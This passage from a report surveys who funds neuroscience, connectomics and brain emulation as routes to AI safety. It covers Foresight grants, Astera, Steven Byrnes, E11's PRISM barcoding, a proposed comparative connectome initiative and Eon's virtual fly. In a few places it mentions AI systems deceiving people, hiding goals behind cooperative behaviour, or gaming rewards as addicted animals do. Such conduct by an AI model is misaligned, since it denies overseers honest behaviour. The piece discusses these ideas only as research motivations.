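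Foresight hopes such designs will be easier to interpret and closer to human thinking. They could also make AI more capable, which Steven Byrnes worries research on the cortex could do.

Two other grants were for better ways to map brain wiring. Richie Kohman of Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, is writing a "master protocol" for preparing whole mammalian brains so that researchers can trace their connections with light microscopes. The other grantee proposed making human brain mapping much faster by swelling the tissue and imaging it with X-rays, and made the familiar argument that such maps would help with alignment by explaining traits such as empathy.

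The clearest published result is *The State of Brain Emulation*, a report on the prospects for human brain emulation that Foresight paid for in the hope of attracting talent and funding to the field. Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* announced its publication in November 2025. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the report's authors writes that he once found the idea of brain emulation absurd. After a year of research for the 175-page report, he thought recent advances had opened a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

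That sum is a thousand times the usual maximum for a Nodes grant, so Foresight could never pay for the map itself. A report that persuades richer donors might be a better use of its money than another small experiment. But the report isn't neutral, because Foresight commissioned it partly to build enthusiasm, and one of its authors, Maximilian Schons, appears on Foresight's grantee lists under Eon Systems.

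Some projects in the neurotechnology category involve little or no brain research. One team set out to train AI systems to represent themselves and others more similarly. The team hypothesized that this "self-other overlap" would make a system less likely to deceive people, and that the method would work for both language models and agents that learn from rewards. The idea resembles some accounts of human empathy, but researchers can test it entirely on artificial networks, so the project is much closer to ordinary alignment research than the nanoparticle work is and could produce results much sooner.

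Other grantees planned to simulate how a brain grows from a single precursor cell and to devise a Turing test for computer copies of animals. Grantees also planned to review brain-computer interfaces, which let a brain and a machine exchange signals, and assess whether they could help people supervise very capable AI within five years. The Society Library received support to adapt its debate-mapping software so that funders could follow competing claims about neurotechnology.

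### New rules and weaker safety criteria

When Foresight launched the Nodes, it began to favor "AI-first" projects, which use AI as their main tool, and applicants who will work in person at one of its hubs. It makes funding-only grants in exceptional cases. These rules suit a small team building models from existing brain data, but they would be awkward for someone developing nanoparticles in a Minnesota laboratory, work that Foresight funded a year earlier.

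Foresight's stated purpose for funding neuroscience has also changed. In the first version of the Nodes program, Foresight said it cared about neurotechnology "specifically for its potential to improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances". It judged neuroscience proposals by their effect on AI risk but did not apply that test to longevity or nanotechnology proposals.

The October 2026 call narrows the neuroscience area to whole brain emulation. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* begins its case for emulation with neuroscience and medicine, then cites digital longevity, cognitive enhancement, space exploration and the nature of sentience. It says these reasons alone justify enthusiasm, and that progress toward AGI has made the work more urgent. It ends with the safety argument that an emulation could be an alternative to misaligned AI.

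Foresight still lists the criterion about existential risk from AI, but no longer includes the exemption. It now lists the same criterion for grants to preserve human organs and build tiny machines. It's hard to see how reviewers could apply it strictly to those projects, so listing it is weaker evidence of a safety motive than it used to be.

### Other AI safety funders

Applicants to the October call can let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans four rounds of grants a year. Its first backers include two of the largest donors to AI safety, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This gives emulation researchers a chance at funding from donors much richer than Foresight.

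No known neuroscience grant from the larger AI safety funders was clearly made for safety reasons. These funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Longview Philanthropy, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports individuals and new projects. Manifund hosted Foresight's request, but there is no known separate neuroscience grant on Manifund.

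This is fairly weak evidence that such grants don't exist. To be sure, someone would have to read every entry in the funders' lists, and for 2025 alone Coefficient listed 226 AI safety grants, Manifund 234 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 89. Some grants are also private. A project like Byrnes's would be easy to miss because it would probably be listed as AI safety research, and the entry might not mention brains.

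The gap matters because these funders are much bigger than Foresight. Coefficient gave an estimated $400 million to AI safety in 2025. If 1% of that had gone to neuroscience, it would be about twice what Foresight has ever spent on the subject.

The Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the British government, may be an exception. In the fund's first round, the government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and funded 60, in fields that included mathematics, economics and cognitive science. But cognitive scientists often study thinking without measuring brains, so a grant in that field isn't necessarily a neuroscience grant. Any neuroscience grant from the fund would also include government money.

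None of these funders seems to have published a reason for backing or rejecting neuroscience as a whole, but their general policies offer some clues. Tallinn's published priorities are mostly ways to restrict AI, such as certifying data centers, imposing speed limits and requiring off-switches. They also include constructive uses of AI, such as tools that assist human intelligence, but they don't include brain research. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own investigations, so neuroscientists may need to get its attention first. The UK institute judged proposals partly on whether the results would be "actionable", which is hard to show for research whose benefits depend on years of further work.

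The Long-Term Future Fund also became more selective. Bergal (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund's applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available for the kinds of projects it funds had fallen. Under its new standard, the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. The higher standard isn't specific to neuroscience, but it seems likely to affect speculative projects with distant benefits most.

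Some very small programs explicitly include neurotechnology. In early 2025, SHIFT, Edge City and Nodes launched grants for "d/acc", the idea of speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. They offered $5,000–15,000 for prototypes and $20,000–40,000 for more established teams. The grants covered six fields, including neurotechnology, biosecurity and cyber defense, so they are mixed-purpose at most.

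### Who pays for Steven Byrnes's research

Byrnes is the clearest example of someone paid by a safety donor to study the brain, although he does no experiments. Until early 2021 he was a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit laboratory in the Boston area, and wrote about AI safety in his spare time. He then announced a grant that would let him work on it full-time for a year. He planned to research what algorithm the human brain runs and apply what he learned to AGI safety.

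Byrnes thanked Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Barnes had presumably won, and a comment under the announcement indicates that she was also funding several other researchers. Byrnes didn't publish the amount of the grant. He presented it as support for AGI safety research, so it counts as explicit safety funding.

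The Astera Institute has supported Steven Byrnes since August 2022, according to The Org's page on him. Byrnes also writes on his website that he moved from grants to Astera. He is one of the institute's three current Fellows, along with the computational neuroscientist Randy O'Reilly and Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing and open science.

Astera typically supports Fellows for several years and gives them "maximum autonomy". The fellowship exists to give exceptional people time and freedom, whatever their subject, so the money is best treated as mixed-purpose. In Byrnes's case, it pays for work that Astera describes as AGI safety research, done "mostly via thinking about neuroscience and algorithms". The institute does not seem to have published the amount, but one researcher without a laboratory must cost a tiny fraction of its neuroscience budget.

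The fellowship now pays for less neuroscience than it once did. In his review of 2025, *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says that in 2024 he made huge progress on how the brain might produce innate social drives, such as compassion and the desire to follow norms. He then felt that further neuroscience work had diminishing returns, and spent 2025 trying to apply his ideas to alignment, which he found much harder.

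Byrnes's experience is useful evidence about the case for funding brain research, because he is one of its strongest advocates and found that the hardest part was using what he already knew. More data could still help, since his theory of social drives could be wrong and detailed maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem might show where. But even a correct theory would be difficult for engineers to use, and few neuroscience grants fund work on that problem.

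### Astera's own neuroscience

Astera Institute sometimes cites safety when it explains its larger program. When it announced Doris Tsao's program, it said that understanding the brain could inspire new ways of "building and steering AI systems", and steering is arguably a safety concern.

In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) explained why the Astera Institute would concentrate on intelligence and the life sciences. They argued that both areas involve risky, long-term work that governments and markets neglect, and that they know both subjects well. They said progress could help improve humanity's future, but did not mention AI safety or alignment. Two days later, McCaleb described the aim of the institute's AGI work as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI".

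Tsao's research plan is mainly about perception. She suspects that the brain represents the world by combining basic units according to rules, much as a language combines words. Her team will first record neural activity while animals see and do many different things, and use the recordings to work out the units and rules. It will then try to write artificial patterns into the brain to test whether they change the animal's perception as the theory predicts. Coinlive reports that Astera is recording from mice as they perform tasks, and that it plans to move on to monkeys and humans.

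Success would reveal a lot about how brains represent objects and probably less about why people care for one another. Astera pays Byrnes to think about how to give AI good motives, so it is odd that it spends far more on the kind of knowledge he would prefer to see arrive later. A donor could reasonably fund both, since nobody knows which approach will be useful, but the two programs don't form a single safety strategy.

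Some of Astera's money may also not be ordinary philanthropy. The institute treats grants and investments as a continuum, and complains that with a grant "we lose 100% of our capital 100% of the time". McCaleb and Chou list for-profit investments among the tools their divisions can use, along with hiring, contracts and competitions. If Astera invests part of its pledged money in companies, it could get some of it back and spend it again. The pledges for neuroscience and AGI are therefore better read as upper limits on Astera's donations than as forecasts of them.

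## Brain-wiring maps proposed as a guide to AI goals

Steven Byrnes would rather donors fund maps of brain wiring than research into how the cortex learns. He gave his reasons in 2023, in an argument about whether cheaper connectomics would make the arrival of AGI safer or more dangerous.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts by function. He thinks the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "steering subsystem", supply innate drives and determine what counts as a reward.

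Byrnes wants researchers to understand the steering subsystem long before the cortex, so that they know how to give AI good motives before they can make it much more capable. A delay in understanding the cortex would also leave more time for alignment research. But he thinks neuroscience is on course to understand the cortex first, because almost all the best researchers with a talent for AI study the learning regions. They ask how reward signals change what the brain has learned, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates those signals.

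A wiring map could help with both questions, but Byrnes argues that it would help much more with the second. Learning shapes the connections in an adult cortex, so mapping them is like copying the numbers inside a trained neural network. The copy shows what the network learned but gives only indirect clues about how the training worked. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of circuits specialized for particular jobs, and a map of those circuits would come much closer to showing how they work.

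Researchers have mostly ignored these circuits unless they were relevant to a disease. They know a lot about hunger circuits, for example, because they study obesity. Cheap wiring maps would cover the neglected circuits too, including those behind social instincts. Byrnes therefore expects cheaper connectomics to help alignment more than it helps AI capability.

He presents this as his opinion, not a consensus. He says he is far from an expert on mapping techniques and hopes only to do better than chance at predicting such things.

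One reason for doubt is that a whole-brain map includes the cortex. Andrew Payne co-founded E11 Bio, one of the mapping groups Byrnes recommended. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), Payne says a mouse connectome could reveal blueprints for AI that is safer, more energy-efficient and able to keep learning. If he is right about energy efficiency and continued learning, the balance between safety and capability is less favorable than Byrnes thinks. A donor who wanted only the safety benefit could pay to map the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

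### What a wiring map leaves out

Byrnes acknowledges that even a perfect map would need a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments. It would also miss some of the brain's signals, such as neuropeptides, which are chemical messengers that can act well beyond a single connection. Byrnes would therefore like maps that also show which cells make neuropeptides and which respond to them. He would prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

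A more general objection, which also appears in Amaranth's roadmap, is that structure doesn't reveal function. The roundworm is the standard example. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 but still can't simulate the animal properly.

The best counterexample comes from fruit flies. According to Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains* (2025), researchers built a model of the fly's visual system from the wiring of about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They kept the real connections but left other properties adjustable, such as how strongly the neurons affect each other, and trained the model to detect motion in videos. Its artificial neurons then behaved much like the real ones, although the researchers had not fitted them to recordings of those neurons.

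This is encouraging, but the fly researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion and could train the model to do the same. Nobody can yet specify the equivalent task for compassion. A map of the hypothalamus might help researchers guess the task, but they would start with much less knowledge than the fly researchers had.

Timing is also a problem. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, but stressed that this was a weak claim. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led work on the fly connectome replied that expecting even a mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. The engineer thought primate maps were feasible in the next few decades and expected AGI to arrive well before whole brain emulation. No complete mouse connectome exists yet, so a primate map this decade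 looks very unlikely.

### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structures in place, label the tissue so that the edges of cells stand out, and then image it. Electrons don't penetrate far, so researchers using an electron microscope must first cut the tissue into extremely thin slices.

Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. Tracing is hardest with axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's signals, because they can be so thin that the software loses track of them. It may make a false split, which breaks one neuron into two, or a false merge, which joins two neurons into one. In the last step, proofreading, people look for these errors and correct them.

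A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The biggest electron-microscope map of mouse brain tissue, MICrONS, covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* warns that the follow-up program will take many years, because the whole brain is about 500 times larger. Balwit reports that imaging the whole brain in five years would take about 20 electron microscopes running around the clock, each costing several million dollars.

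Imaging is still the cheap part. Payne reproduces estimates from a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British health research charity, for mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes:

- Imaging would cost up to $300 million over five years.
- Lining up the images and tracing neurons by computer would cost $400 million a year for two years.
- Human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion and take 7–15 years.

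The total is roughly $8–22 billion. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of it, but on these figures the share ranges from about 86% to 95%. The other steps cost about $1.1 billion, so even eliminating proofreading would make a mouse connectome only 7 to 20 times cheaper, well short of the 100-fold reduction that E11 wants.

Payne says storing the raw images of a single mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Laboratories would have to process the images as they arrive and keep only a much smaller version.

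### Swelling the brain and giving neurons barcodes

E11 Bio's method, PRISM, replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve the thinnest axons, so E11 enlarges the brain tissue using a technique called expansion microscopy. Researchers fill a slice of brain with a gel much like the absorbent material in diapers. When they rinse it, the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly in all directions, so details that were too close together to distinguish become visible.

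The second part of PRISM helps the software tell neurons apart. Researchers use harmless viruses to make each neuron produce a random selection of small protein tags. They wash the tissue with a series of glowing antibodies, each sticking to one kind of tag. The combination of tags works as a barcode. If the software finds two fragments with the same barcode on either side of a gap, they probably belong to the same neuron. If the barcode changes partway along a fiber, the software has probably joined two neurons by mistake.

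E11 demonstrated barcodes with 18 tags. Each tag is either present or absent, so there are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, possible combinations. In a whole mouse brain, each combination would belong to about 270 neurons on average. But duplicates matter only where the software might confuse the neurons that share them. If *k* is the number of tags and all combinations are equally likely, the chance that a neuron shares its barcode with at least one of *N* others is approximately:

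$$P \approx 1 - e^{-N/2^k}$$

With 18 tags, a neuron with 1,000 neighbors has about a 0.4% chance of sharing its barcode with one of them. That might be good enough for a small block of tissue, but axons can run across the brain, so a connectome is easier to check if almost every barcode is unique. With 33 tags, fewer than 1% of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a barcode with any other neuron. Real tags won't be equally common, so more will probably be needed. Payne hopes to reach billions of combinations, which is about the right scale.

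PRISM also has to make the other steps cheaper. Payne expects light microscopes to image a brain at a tenth of the cost of electron microscopes, and more efficient software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. Applied to Wellcome's figures, these savings would bring imaging down to about $30 million and tracing to $8–80 million. A first map could then cost around $100 million, but only if proofreading cost almost nothing.

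### What E11 has demonstrated

E11 published its first full results in October 2025, about half a year later than Payne had planned. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) tested PRISM on part of a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory. The team included researchers from E11, the Francis Crick Institute in London and MIT.

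The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than single-color images did, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which the Foresight Institute funded. The software could also reconnect neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometers. The improvement applied to neurons that carried the genetic labels (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*), but a connectome also has to include neurons without them.

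An eightfold improvement is impressive for a first version, but not nearly enough. If it cut the cost of proofreading by the same factor, Wellcome's $7–21 billion figure would fall to about $0.9–2.6 billion. This is only a rough guide, because how much accuracy affects cost depends on which errors remain.

PRISM can also show molecules that a black-and-white electron microscope image can't, such as markers of cell type. Payne says E11 can detect more than 20 kinds of information in the same tissue. This added detail may be as valuable to Byrnes as the lower price, because he wants to connect the wiring of the hypothalamus to the chemicals its cells use.

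Payne planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, and to map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Five tenfold increases multiply the volume by 100,000, so the plan implies a starting volume of about 0.005 cubic millimeters and about half a cubic millimeter by the end of 2026.

E11 has competition from LICONN, another group's method that also uses expansion and light microscopes. LICONN expands the tissue several times and reconstructs neurons from their shapes, and its developers checked by hand that people could follow the neurons, according to preLights. E11 plans to borrow from it. Better AI could also make proofreading cheaper without barcodes. Balwit wrote in early 2025 that people were still better than software at spotting tracing errors, but that advantage may not last.

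### How low the price might go

The estimated cost of a mouse connectome depends a lot on whether it is the first map or a later one made with the same equipment.

| Source of estimate | Price of one mouse connectome | What the price assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | about $8–22 billion | Electron microscopes and human proofreading |
| E11, reported by Balwit | $100 million | Light microscopes, with a complete map in five years |
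| Marblestone and Payne | about $30 million | Technology of the "near future", with later maps costing less |
| Payne | tens of millions of dollars, perhaps $10 million | A later map, after E11 has paid for development and microscopes |
| Mineault and colleagues | $7 million | A later map, after $10 million for equipment, if barcodes eliminate the proofreading bottleneck |

The four low estimates are not independent, because Payne was involved in all of them. Payne's $10 million figure comes from a post by Sam Rodriques, one of the PRISM researchers, and the post's title included the condition "if it eliminates proofreading".

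Wellcome's estimate is based on older technology, so it isn't a fair forecast of what a map will cost in 2030. But the fly connectome gives some idea of how far costs have to fall. It cost over $40 million for about 140,000 neurons, or nearly $300 per neuron, while a mouse connectome at $30 million would cost about 43 cents per neuron.

A human connectome, which would be the most useful kind for Byrnes, is much further off. The neuroscientist Moritz Helmstaedter has proposed making one within a decade with thousands of electron microscopes. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* reports his estimate that this would take $10–20 billion in investment.

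### Who pays for E11 Bio

Payne and Todd Huffman founded E11 in 2021 as one of the first focused research organizations. Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launched it, creates and supports such organizations. Convergent Research's project page, *E11 Bio*, lists four supporters: Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel, and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

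Convergent doesn't give the amounts or the donors' reasons. Fickel also supports E11 through the Amaranth Foundation, and his funding is mixed-purpose. The other three donors don't seem to have publicly given AI safety as a reason for supporting E11. E11 cites safety alongside brain disorders, brain-computer interfaces and brain simulation, so their gifts are best treated as recipient-argued. The Foresight Institute's past grant to Payne is the only known explicit safety funding connected to E11, and Foresight's grants are small.

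E11's total budget is probably in the tens of millions of dollars. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* says focused research organizations typically start with $50–100 million for five to seven years. It also says Convergent has invested $400 million in about a dozen of them, which averages about $33 million each. Either figure could be wrong for E11, and neither shows how much came from donors who care about AI safety.

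A term of five to seven years would end between 2026 and 2028, before Payne's target date for a whole mouse brain. E11 can develop the tools in that time, but someone else will probably have to pay for the map.

Governments already fund similar work for medical reasons. NINDS, the US institute for neurological disorders, describes 11 grants under a federal program called BRAIN CONNECTS, some for mapping the mouse brain with electron microscopes. The program aims to improve the diagnosis and treatment of brain diseases. The NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, likewise says the ultimate goal of its latest call for technology to map whole-brain wiring is to treat and cure brain disorders. These grants could produce the maps Byrnes wants, but they don't count as AI safety funding.

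### The Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative

Marblestone and Payne want the federal government to pay for the mapping itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published their proposal in August 2025 in a collection of projects to prepare for advanced AI. They ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation (NSF) an extra $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total. About $50 million would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and the other $100 million to staff, supplies, computing and looking after the data.

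Proponents argue that current training methods shape an AI system's outward behavior but may leave its hidden goals untouched. They compare such a system to a sociopath who can seem cooperative without feeling empathy. Mammals have several deep-brain circuits that push them toward bonding, parenting and play, and the circuits' reward signals sometimes compete. Engineers might design better rewards for AI if they could see how these circuits keep each other in check.

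Even so, an AI system with rewards modeled on a mammal's could find unintended ways to obtain them, as mammals do when they become addicted to drugs.

Marblestone and Payne chose five brains from animals with very different social lives. A male and a female laboratory mouse would provide a baseline. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are territorial and more closely related to primates, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Circuits that all these animals share might be basic to mammals, while differences might help explain why some species are more cooperative.

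But the species differ in many other ways. Naked mole-rats live underground, so an unusual circuit in a mole-rat might have nothing to do with cooperation. With only one vole, researchers couldn't tell whether a feature was typical of voles or peculiar to that animal. A cleaner test would compare prairie voles with closely related voles that don't form pairs, as studies of pair bonding often do. The five maps would be good for suggesting ideas, but researchers would need more animals and experiments to confirm those ideas.

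Under the ambitious five-year schedule, the team would install its microscopes and release images of about ten cubic millimeters of brain in the first year. It would finish the male mouse by the end of the second year, label the reward circuits in the third, and add the three other species in the fourth. Alignment researchers would also search the maps for steering circuits at a hackathon in the fourth year, and the team would finalize the data in the fifth. The schedule has no completion date for the female mouse.

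Two years to map a whole mouse brain is much less than the five that Payne predicted eight months earlier, although the project would have far more equipment than E11 has. The other animals' brains may also be harder to map, because scientists have better genetic tools for mice than for most mammals, and a tree shrew's brain is about six times as heavy as a mouse's. The cost of each brain could therefore differ greatly from the $30 million average.

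Both men disclose in the proposal that they have an interest in the outcome. The initiative would be a "sibling" of E11, using the same kind of technology and following the organizational model that Marblestone helped create. Their interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and they probably know more about the costs than almost anyone else, but Congress would be wise to get an independent estimate.

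### A White House endorsement without money

Nobody seems to have funded the initiative, but it has some political support. *Science*, a White House report on research policy from July 2026, suggests that a "hypothetical X-Lab" could map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals. X-Labs are independent research teams that NSF funds outside universities. The report cites Marblestone and Payne and proposes that the maps could help explain depression, addiction and autism, and could guide the design of more robust AI by showing how brains control impulses and pursue long-term goals.

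The suggestion comes with no budget. The first X-Labs topic, which NSF (2026) announced in May, was quantum technology. A second topic, on sensing and imaging, is closer to connectome mapping, since its listed challenges include recording activity across a whole brain at the level of single cells. But a connectome project maps the connections between neurons rather than their activity.

Some neuroscientists are wary of the idea. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for 'moonshot infrastructure' for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah worries that large projects will crowd out curiosity-driven research when federal money is already short. Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard pioneer of connectomics, points out that the field began in universities and would never have existed if everyone in it had wanted to get rich. Marblestone and Payne ask for new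 money, which would partly answer Shepherd's concern. The $30 million a year they request equals about 9% of the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget, so Congress could do real damage if it took the money from existing grants instead.

The White House report also mentions matching grants from philanthropists, so AI safety donors might be able to pay for part of the work. The report's budget guidance is for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. If the money arrived then and the project kept to its schedule, the first mouse connectome would be ready in late 2029 and the full set in 2032.

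## Brain emulation: who pays, and whether it would reduce AI risk

Even a perfect connectome shows the brain's wiring at only one moment. To turn one into an emulation, researchers also need rules for how each neuron responds to the signals it receives and how experience changes the connections.

The rules for how a neuron responds to its inputs are the easier part. A neuron combines signals from its neighbors and, within thousandths of a second, fires a spike if their total is large enough. Researchers have had good equations for this for decades, but the more detailed ones take much more computing. A model neuron with separate branches needs about 100 times as much as one that treats the cell as a single point.

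The rules for how connections between neurons change are much harder to find, because several kinds of change happen at once. Some connections strengthen or weaken for a second or so after a burst of activity, and others for hours. Over days or weeks, neurons also grow new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on more complicated chemistry inside the cell, and researchers can't follow them closely in a living brain because the methods that show every connection destroy the tissue.

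An emulation without these rules would have fixed connections, so it couldn't learn or form new memories, though it might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules could be worse. Antidepressants, tranquilizers and lack of sleep can change people's moods and memory without changing most of their brain's wiring, so a copy with small chemical errors might resemble the original person on a permanent course of drugs. That matters a lot to donors who hope for a digital person they can trust.

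Researchers could look for the rules neurons follow by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the results. According to a 2026 memo on emulation and AI risk, a million measurements would cost an estimated $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, because nobody has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

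### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had "uploaded" a fly.

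The engineers' own account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. They combined models that other researchers had already published. The main brain model comes from a 2024 study led by Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon. The model has about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million connections. Incoming signals raise a neuron's charge, which gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires if its charge reaches a threshold. The connectome determines which neurons receive each spike. Software predicts which chemical messenger each neuron uses, and therefore whether its spikes excite or inhibit the receiving neurons.

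The body is a separate model with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly and placed in a physics simulator. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If a leg touches virtual sugar, the program activates the matching taste neurons, and the brain model calculates how the activity spreads. The program then uses the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body to adjust the fly's movement. Two kinds of neuron control steering, for example, and another controls forward speed. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next exchange.

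Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, so the brain model doesn't compute how to walk. Eon's engineers compare this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons and uses them in combination. Eon reads only a few, and its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

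Eon Systems lists other gaps in its virtual fly. The fly has a model of part of the visual system, but the engineers call its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Shapes that loom toward the fly can trigger escape neurons in the brain model, but the team hasn't connected those neurons to the body. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the virtual fly doesn't react differently to sugar after a meal, as a real fly would.

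Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that making a virtual fly walk is weak evidence of an accurate brain model. The team connected the same kind of virtual fly body to a simulated roundworm brain with about 300 neurons and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says that a random network connected this way might also produce a walking fly. He adds that Eon hasn't published enough detail to show that its model is any more accurate than a random one.

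Shiu partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The worm experiment doesn't show that Eon's brain model is worthless. Shiu's 2024 study had already used the model, without a body, to reproduce some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming. That is better evidence for the model than the video, which adds little to it. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the virtual world may be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The fly eats when it finds sugar and grooms when it meets dust, so viewers can't tell whether it is choosing.

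A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the simulated fly behaves the same way. If it does, the wiring contributes little to the behavior. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on ways to validate emulations, also wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing anything. These patterns could differ even if the emulation passed every behavioral test.

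### Who pays for Eon

Eon is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The venture capital firm Untapped Ventures has announced an investment in it. The announcement refers to the "recent completion of a mouse brain map" with about 75 million neurons, but the MICrONS map covers only a cubic millimeter of mouse brain.

Eon Systems does not seem to have published how much money it has raised. An apparent draft of a new company website lists 13 staff and an array of custom-built microscopes, which together must cost millions of dollars a year. The Foresight Institute's grants to people at Eon are far too small to cover that, so most of the money probably comes from investors and, like Starbloom's, doesn't count as philanthropy.

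Eon's stated purpose includes safety. The draft website gives Eon's mission as brain emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence". Eon Systems' *Upload the Human*, another apparent draft, calls Eon's plan the "only credible path to aligned superintelligence" and says "A digital human is aligned by definition." It also lists a price of $100,000 per upload by the sixth year. Eon may never have meant to publish either page in this form, so neither is strong evidence of its current plans.

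The claim about alignment is much too strong. People often harm each other, especially when they have much more power than others, and a digital person who could think faster and copy themselves might be very powerful. Even a kind person might not stay kind after being emulated. The claim also assumes a nearly perfect copy. Such a copy would need rules for how the brain changes, which Eon's fly lacks.

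The schedule also looks unrealistic. According to Eon's draft website, the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimeters of mouse brain and is now scanning one cubic millimeter a month. At that rate, scanning a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years. The company says it is speeding up, but a human brain is more than 2,000 times larger than a mouse's.

Eon's engineers explain that they trained the virtual fly's walking controllers and set the links between its brain and body by hand. This contradicts another claim on the draft website, that the fly uses "no machine learning" and no hand-coded behaviors. Donors would do better to rely on the engineers' technical account.

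### A small field with large bills

The State of Brain Emulation Report, which the Foresight Institute funded, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. Its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, presents the field's small size as an opportunity, because almost any new donor could make a noticeable difference.

It also gives rough cost estimates. Emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a bee's, would probably cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and might be possible within the decade. Emulating a mouse brain would cost $1 billion or more. Emulating a human brain would cost at least $10 billion and would need a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

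The same list puts a first mouse connectome at $100 million or more. If both figures are roughly right, the connectome would be about a tenth of the cost of a mouse emulation. Most of the rest would presumably go toward recording brain activity, collecting molecular data, and testing models against living animals.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The amount of data researchers can collect has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so at that rate it would take almost four decades before researchers could collect data as complete from a mouse as from a fly. The report therefore predicts that researchers will learn how structure relates to function in small animals, then use those relationships to fill in what they can't record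 in large ones.

Maximilian Schons's optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He says either could easily cost ten times as much, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years. His forecast also depends on researchers first succeeding with a smaller brain.

None of the donors covered so far has announced a grant for brain emulation that would cover even a fly's. Astera's $600 million pledge would be enough, but it is for Doris Tsao's research on perception.

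### Why emulations might come too late

Supporters hope emulated people could help humanity through the arrival of AGI. Developers could copy a trusted expert many times and run the copies quickly, so that the copies, which would have human values, could check what AI systems were doing at every step. Some supporters also hope an emulated person could gradually become superintelligent while remaining humane.

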